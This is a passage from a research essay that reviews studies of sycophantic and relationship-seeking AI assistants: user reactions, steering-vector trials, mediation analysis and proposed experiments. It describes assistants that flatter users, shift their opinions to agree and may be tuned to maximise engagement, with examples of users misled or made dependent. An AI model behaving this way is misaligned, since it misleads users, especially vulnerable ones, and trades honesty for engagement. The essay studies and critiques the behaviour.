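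Having noticed it, people did very different things:

- Many told ChatGPT to challenge them, or learned to ask questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted. One person suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether bananas had caused an allergic reaction.
- Some stopped reading the compliments and skipped to the answer.
- Others moved to a different model. One was pleased when Grok called an offensive joke rude.
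- A few gave up personal conversations with AI altogether. One of them thought that loneliness had led them to accept the flattery.

People who skip the compliments still engage, but evidently for the answers. The best examples of enjoyment without trust are users who knew about the flattery and welcomed it. One such user, who thought ChatGPT had learned to flatter from its users, admitted to liking plenty of affirmation. Users who valued validation were often dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, had low self-esteem, or had few people to support them.

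For other users, the pleasure depended on believing the praise. One was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept saying so, but lost all motivation and abandoned it after learning that the model tended to please people. The singer can enjoy her friend's compliments because her teacher tells her the truth, whereas someone who has only the flatterer has more to lose by finding out that the praise was flattery. Some of Sun and Wang's participants resented an assistant that flattered them and shifted its opinion, which also suggests that recognising flattery can spoil the pleasure.

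It is hard to know how common each reaction is. Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and that a similar share expressed serious concern. Word lists are a crude way to measure feelings, and people who were content to have stopped using ChatGPT would have had little reason to post about it.

### How much is too much

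In the earlier experiments, extra sycophancy didn't raise ratings above those of a default assistant, as one might expect it to if validation is a reward. The kind of validation also seems to matter, since the raters recruited by Rehani and colleagues preferred excitement to obsequiousness. These raters also stated how much they would want to use the chatbot themselves. The correlations below come from two samples of nearly 300 people each.

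| Aspect of sycophancy | Correlation with intention to use | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.29 and 0.32 | Yes |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.01 and 0.07 | No |
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | −0.18 and −0.23 | Yes |

The raters were reading somebody else's conversation, so the chatbot wasn't agreeing with them. Unlike someone discussing their own plan, they had no self-image to protect. The study therefore shows which manners people find attractive, but it could easily miss the pleasure of being agreed with.

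People also seem to prefer personality in moderation. In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that expressed all five major personality traits, including agreeableness, at a low, medium or high level. The medium version received the highest average ratings for intelligence, enjoyment, humanlike qualities, trust, likeability and intention to adopt it. It scored significantly higher than the low version on all six measures, but significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The evidence against too little personality is therefore stronger than the evidence against too much.

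These results are also only indirect evidence about agreement, because all five traits changed together. An assistant might have scored badly for talking too much, even if people liked its agreeableness. Participants also rated assistants higher when their personalities were more alike. Few people are extreme on all five traits, so the medium assistant may have done well partly because it resembled most of its users.

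### Whether the pleasure lasts

Compliments may please less when they come daily from the same person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest trial to test this sort of fading. The trial varied how strongly an assistant tried to form a relationship with its user, through behaviour such as humour, claims to have feelings and experiences, and signs of personal interest. Such relationship-seeking is broader than agreement, and an assistant could do all of these things while disagreeing with the user.

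The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity, *v*, that corresponded to relationship-seeking. As the model wrote, they changed its internal state *h* to

*h* + λ*v*

where a positive λ made the model friendlier and a negative one made it more distant. This let them adjust the behaviour in even steps, much as a pharmacologist varies a dose, and users could not easily talk the model out of it. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, with λ running from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

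People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable than the distant ones, but no more helpful. As with *Vibe Check*, moderate versions appealed most, with the peak here at about λ = 0.5.

The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to about 4 in the twentieth. Their scores fell by 0.17 points per session while the distant versions' scores rose by 0.19, so people were getting used to both. At that rate, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, although a four-week trend may not continue in a straight line.

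On average, wanting grew over the month while liking for the relationship-seeking versions declined. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of its growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. By the end, people who had used these versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future (by 5.8 points).

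The same was not true of most individuals:

| Change over four weeks | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Liked the assistant more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the last group, who liked the assistant less but wanted it more, as showing signs of dependency. But if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would be in that group by chance, since 41.1% liked the assistant less and 68.2% wanted it more (0.411 × 0.682). The actual share is a little lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The comparison between versions is a better reason for concern, because for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking assistant instead of a distant one, about one more ended up in the last group.

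At the end of the trial, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the assistant rather than leave at once. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. Attachment could explain the difference, but so could manners, since leaving without a word may feel ruder after twenty conversations than after one. People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions as a group than to the distant ones.

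Validation kept its appeal better in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. As the weeks passed, people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic assistant, while the improvement in their mood held steady or shrank slightly. In the four-week trial, people felt less understood each week, whichever version they used. One possible reason is that people tire of repeated jokes and claims of friendship sooner than of approval for each new decision. This is only a guess, because the trials also used different models and topics.

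Neither trial shows that enjoyment brings people back voluntarily, because both paid participants to return on a schedule. The closest participants came to a free choice was whether to drop out. In the three-week trial, dropout did not differ significantly between the three assistants, though anyone who left early would lose a $10 bonus.

### Affirmation for people who need encouragement

Enjoying validation need not be a weakness. Someone who has spent years with a partner who belittled them may need to hear that their feelings make sense before they can do anything else. Users of the Reddit forum studied by Noshin and colleagues said much the same, and some said that ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. A few credited it with saving their lives. A commenter who claimed to work in mental health argued that ChatGPT did more than flatter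 people, because it gave them credit for coming this far and having the courage to seek help.

Another commenter compared this with "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle that a therapist should accept clients whatever they say or feel. The comparison supports warmth more than sycophancy, because a therapist can accept a client completely without agreeing that the client's sister is plotting against them. Encouragement isn't sycophantic under Li and colleagues' rule either, as long as the advice stays sound.

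Noshin and colleagues accept part of the defence. They think removing sycophancy entirely would be a mistake, and suggest that affirmation could help vulnerable people under professional supervision. But the same people may be least able to resist affirmation. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, notes that people in mental health settings experience kind, validating conversations as positive. It also argues that feeling understood can itself lead someone to accept whatever a chatbot tells them.

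The long trials found little sign that pleasant conversations did people lasting good. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking assistants improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health by the end of the month. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people.

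However, both trials recruited from the general population, and most of their participants were not in crisis. The trials found no benefit on average, but a small number of isolated people could still have been helped or harmed. Testimonials can't show which, because someone whom validation had badly misled might describe it just as warmly as someone it had helped.

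## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

If the woman with the coffee van opens the assistant again the following Tuesday, that visit alone doesn't favour any of the explanations, because trust, a sense of obligation, enjoyment or a well-trained model could each have brought her back. Knowing what would have kept her away would distinguish them more clearly.

The table shows what each explanation predicts on four questions. The training column covers only the stronger claim, that tuning produces whatever keeps people engaged. The weaker claim, that tuning explains why assistants agree so much, is compatible with any of these answers.

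| Does engagement… | Trust | Social pressure | Training | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last when trust falls? | No | Yes | No clear prediction | Yes, unless the pleasure depends on believing the praise |
| last when nobody observes and leaving costs nothing? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| stay the same when a script or an untuned model gives the same agreement? | Yes | Yes, if the script seems as human | No, tuned replies hold people better | Yes |
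| last for weeks? | Yes, until mistakes come to light | Probably not, unless people grow attached | Yes, if the developer selects for return visits | Only if approval doesn't grow stale |

If several explanations are partly right, engagement should fall in more than one of these tests without disappearing in any.

### What existing results suggest

The evidence is mixed on whether people engage less when their trust falls. Some Reddit users still enjoyed ChatGPT's praise after recognising it as flattery, though nobody knows how common they are. But when Cheng and colleagues told people that a human had written a reply, both trust and willingness to return rose. This only moderately supports the trust explanation, because people may also prefer a human's company.

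The goodbye study is weak evidence for the social pressure explanation, since people who answered the chatbot politely seem to have stayed little longer than it took to say goodbye again. Pressure from researchers isn't necessary for long use, since the people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* talked to chatbots for months without a researcher watching.

Such logs are weaker evidence that agreement keeps people talking, because long use can also make an assistant more agreeable. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of two weeks of everyday conversations, in which personalisation often increased agreeableness. Length alone may not be responsible, since inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points on average when Bhattacharjee and colleagues added 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of impersonal, analytical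 conversation. People who stay longer may hear more agreement because they have told the assistant more about themselves.

There is almost no evidence on the question about scripts. Fogg and Nass's flattering computer pleased people in 1997 without any preference tuning, so flattery can work without it. Most recent experiments can't show whether tuning adds anything, because they run every version of the assistant on the same tuned model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, for example, used GPT-4o throughout.

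The evidence on whether the effects last for weeks is stronger, but it concerns feelings more than behaviour. Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking assistant lost some of its appeal over a month, while ratings of its helpfulness held steady. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people felt increasingly understood, even though the researchers wiped the assistant's memory after every conversation. In both trials, the researchers paid participants to come back.

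### Why measuring trust afterwards is not enough

Researchers often randomly assign people to an agreeable or a neutral assistant, then ask how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. If agreement increases both trust and willingness to return, that does not by itself show that trust caused the willingness to return.

Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, set out the usual analysis as three regressions. If *X* is 1 for the agreeable assistant and 0 for the neutral one, *M* is trust and *Y* is willingness to return, these are

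*Y* = *i*₁ + *cX* + error

*M* = *i*₂ + *aX* + error

*Y* = *i*₃ + *c*′*X* + *bM* + error

The *i* terms are constants. The coefficient *c* is the total effect of agreement on willingness to return, and *a* is its effect on trust. Among people who had the same assistant, *b* is the extra willingness to return that goes with each extra point of trust. The product *a* × *b* is the part of the effect that seems to pass through trust, and *c*′ is the remainder.

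Suppose agreement raises trust by 0.5 points and willingness to return by 0.3 points, and each additional point of trust is associated with 0.4 more points of willingness to return. Trust then seems to account for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of the 0.3-point increase, or two thirds.

Random assignment makes *a* and *c* fair estimates of causal effects, because the two groups differed only by chance before they used the assistant. This doesn't hold for *b*, because the study did not randomly assign trust. People who trusted the assistant more may also have enjoyed the conversation more, and that enjoyment may be why they want to return.

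Suppose that, within each group, each point of trust goes with 0.6 points of enjoyment, and each point of enjoyment adds 0.5 points of willingness to return. Enjoyment then accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the apparent 0.4-point effect of trust, which leaves 0.1 for trust itself. Since agreement raises trust by 0.5 points, trust accounts for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the total effect of 0.3, or one sixth. If agreement also raises enjoyment by 0.5 points, enjoyment accounts for the other 0.25.

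The conclusion therefore depends on how much of *b* comes from enjoyment:

| Part of the 0.4 due to enjoyment | Part due to trust | Share of the total effect carried by trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

A study that measured only trust and willingness to return would get the same three regressions in every row. Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues compared five statistical methods on simulated data and found that none removed the bias caused by an unmeasured variable, such as enjoyment.

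Measuring enjoyment helps, but if people enjoy a conversation more because they trust the assistant, holding enjoyment constant would remove part of trust's effect. The estimate of one sixth would then be too low. People may also rate an assistant as trustworthy because they have already decided to use it again, which would make the estimate too high.

Sun and Wang's analysis has this weakness because they measured irritation, social presence and intention to keep using the assistant in the same questionnaire after the chat. The weakness appears differently in the three-week trial, whose mediation analyses attributed 59% of the sycophantic assistant's effect on people's preference for AI advice to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to a better mood. These shares add up to 141%, so they can't be three separate causes. Someone who feels understood will probably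 also rate the conversation as helpful and leave in a better mood.

Another possible shortcut is to check whether agreement has a larger effect on people who already trust AI. In the three-week trial, prior trust in AI advice made no significant difference to the main results. Neither did an agreeable personality, which might make people more prone to social pressure. These results are only weak evidence against either explanation, because the difference in effect between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The trial only just detected the change in people's preference for AI advice, so it could easily have missed a difference of the same size between more and less trusting people.

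### Changing trust directly

In Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto's *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (2013), the quantity of interest is the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step. For trust, it can be written as

*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

Here *Y*(1, *M*(1)) is the woman's willingness to return after using the agreeable assistant, with whatever trust it produced. *Y*(1, *M*(0)) is her willingness to return to the same assistant if she trusted it only as much as she would have trusted the neutral one. Nobody can observe that combination in one person, but researchers can get closer to it by changing how much people trust the assistant.

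In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied an assistant's track record. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. The researchers then observed how far students followed its advice on the fifth question.

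When people received this feedback, they went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, they went along with the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, so a good record gave the model no advantage. Researchers who want to lower people's trust therefore have to show them the mistakes. People outside the laboratory may also need to see mistakes before they trust an assistant less, and the woman with the coffee van might not find out for a year that its figures were wrong.

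Jones and colleagues measured whether people followed the advice, but not whether they wanted to keep talking, and everyone had to complete the same five discussions. A further experiment could begin with the track record. Each participant would then discuss a plan of their own with the same assistant, which would either agree or stay balanced, and the participant could leave at any time.

The best test would compare an assistant that had always been right with one that had been right half the time. On two-option questions, the second assistant's approval carries no information. If people value approval as information, agreement should keep them talking only to the assistant that had always been right. If they enjoy approval for its own sake, agreement from either assistant should keep them talking.

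Researchers could also choose the questions so that the two assistants differed in accuracy but had agreed with the person equally often. Suppose she had got two of the four questions right. An assistant that was always right would agree with her twice. So would an assistant that was right on one of the two she got right and one of the two she got wrong.

Four discussions may not be enough, however. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students whose assistant had been right only half the time still moved about 30 points towards its answer on the final question, on a measure based on their confidence, compared with about 45 points for students whose assistant had always been right. A better test would use a longer record and measure people's trust before they started discussing their own plans. It would also need to hold the assistant's demeanour constant, because flattery was the strategy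 most closely associated with successful persuasion in these experiments.

*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a three-group design for surveys that researchers could adapt:

- One group would get a randomly chosen level of agreement and a randomly chosen track record, and the researchers would measure engagement.
- Another would get only the random level of agreement, and the researchers would measure trust.
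- The remaining group would also get only the random level of agreement, and the researchers would measure engagement without asking about trust.

Together, these groups would show how a change in trust affects engagement, how much agreement changes trust, and how large the total effect is when no questionnaire has prompted people to think about trust.

The design assumes that trust has the same effect however it arises. That is doubtful here, because people may trust an assistant's competence after watching it solve puzzles but trust its goodwill after it praises their plans. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that even experiments can't remove some of the difficulties in showing how an effect comes about.

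When researchers can't set the intermediate step directly, *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests randomly giving some people a nudge that is likely to shift it. For example, researchers could tell half of the users, truthfully, that the assistant tends to agree with everyone. If this warning lowered trust by 0.8 points and willingness to return by 0.08, each point of trust would seem to raise willingness to return by 0.08/0.8 = 0.1 points. But the warning could also make the assistant's praise less enjoyable, in which case 0.1 would overstate the effect of trust.

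### Crossing stance, demeanour and voice

Sun and Wang have already varied stance and demeanour independently, but only in typed conversations. Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned GPT-4o's position in spoken conversations, but not how sycophantic it was. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* compared voice with text but didn't vary agreement. It found better outcomes with voice after adjusting for the time people spent talking, but participants chose how long to talk, so this adjustment has the same problem as adjusting for trust.

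An experiment that varied agreement, demeanour and voice together would need eight versions of the assistant. By the rule for sample size, 800 people would be enough to detect a small overall effect of agreement (0.2 standard deviations), because half of them would have an agreeing assistant, whatever its demeanour or voice. Researchers would need about 3,200 people to detect whether the effect of agreement was larger in speech than in text by the same 0.2 standard deviations.

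If social pressure explains the effect, it should be larger in speech than in text, because a pause or an interruption is more awkward in speech. A fair test would have every version show the user equal attention, perhaps by restating what the user has said, since the active-listening robot got people to say more without endorsing their opinions.

A study under way at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy makes a similar distinction between stance and demeanour. As LaMontagne reports, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. They are studying advice on economically important decisions, in three stages:

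1. They measure both kinds of sycophancy in leading models.
2. They give people assistants set to different levels of sycophancy and measure how far their opinions shift.
3. They examine how sycophancy affects the quality of people's decisions.

They adjust the assistant's answers using both kinds of sycophancy, and ask people how confident they were at the start and how much sycophancy they noticed. This could show whether people still rely on an assistant after noticing its flattery.

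Numerical answers also let researchers separate reliance from good judgement. Suppose the woman expects to make £30,000 in her first year and an honest estimate is £18,000. If she moves halfway towards the honest estimate, she ends up at £24,000. If a sycophantic assistant tells her £24,000 and she trusts it enough to move two thirds of the way, she ends up at £26,000. She has relied more on the sycophantic assistant, but her final figure is £2,000 further from the honest estimate.

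LaMontagne mentions shifts of opinion, reliance and the quality of decisions as outcomes, but no measure of how long people talk or whether they return. The study could therefore reveal a good deal about trust without showing whether trust keeps people engaged.

### Agreement from prewritten replies

To test the training explanation, researchers would need to hold agreement constant and vary the model's training. They could instruct a model to agree both before and after preference tuning, then choose replies that judges rated as equal in agreement and praise. If people still talked longer to the tuned version, something else that tuning added must have kept them talking, such as clearer writing or ending replies with a question.

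Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that would partly tell the explanations apart. They planned to ask 800 Americans multiple-choice questions, some on English and mathematics and others on political and social misperceptions. For 30 of the questions, participants would see an AI answer and rate it from zero to five stars. The answers would follow prewritten templates, so the wording wouldn't depend on whether the AI was right or agreed with the participant. The AI would agree with participants 75% of the time when they were right. When they were wrong, it would agree 45% of the time for some participants and 25% for others.

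Telling some participants the correct answer before they rate the AI's answer, and others only afterwards, could help separate trust from enjoyment. Suppose a participant has chosen a wrong answer, and the AI either repeats it or gives a different wrong one. Once the participant knows the correct answer, neither reply is useful as information. If people still rate the agreeing reply higher, they must like agreement for some other reason. If they prefer it only before they know the correct answer, they were probably treating agreement as a sign that they were right.

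In May 2026 the registry listed the trial as in development. The trial is also meant to measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. That is a stronger commitment than a stated intention, but it doesn't involve a conversation that people could leave or return to. The trial also doesn't compare tuned with untuned models. An AI generated the templates, so if it was a tuned model, they may have some of the appeal that tuning adds.

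### Leaving freely and returning unprompted

To measure whether people want to keep chatting, researchers should pay participants the same amount whether they send one message or fifty and set no limits on length, unlike in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions. The assistant should also accept a goodbye without protest. The goodbye study did part of this, but only after 15 minutes of required chat.

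Researchers could vary social pressure by telling half of the participants that someone will read the transcript, and telling the others, truthfully, that software will count their words and delete the text. If the agreeable assistant kept people three minutes longer than a neutral one when someone would read the transcript, but only two minutes longer when nobody would, being observed would account for one of the three extra minutes.

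To test whether social pressure keeps people talking to the assistant, researchers could let some people close the window silently and ask others to say goodbye first. If agreement makes leaving feel ungracious, it should prolong conversations more among those who have to say goodbye. If having to say goodbye makes no difference, people are probably staying for the advice or the pleasure.

The most direct measure of lasting engagement would be whether participants return to the assistant unprompted. They would keep free access after the study, without being paid or reminded to use it, and the researchers would record who had used it again a week later. The researchers would have to count everyone originally assigned, because looking only at those who came back would leave out people the assistant had annoyed.

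This would take a large sample. For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule becomes *n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ², where *n* is the number of people per group, *p* is the average share who return and Δ is the difference between the two groups. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 people per group. If few people return to an unfamiliar research website, the sample would need to be much larger. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,300 people per group.

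Companies already have enough users to run a field experiment, but neither the Chai trials nor OpenAI's reported check of return visits before the GPT-4o update isolated the effect of agreement. A clearer experiment would give consenting users the same model with the same tone, vary only whether it took their side, and not contact them for a week.
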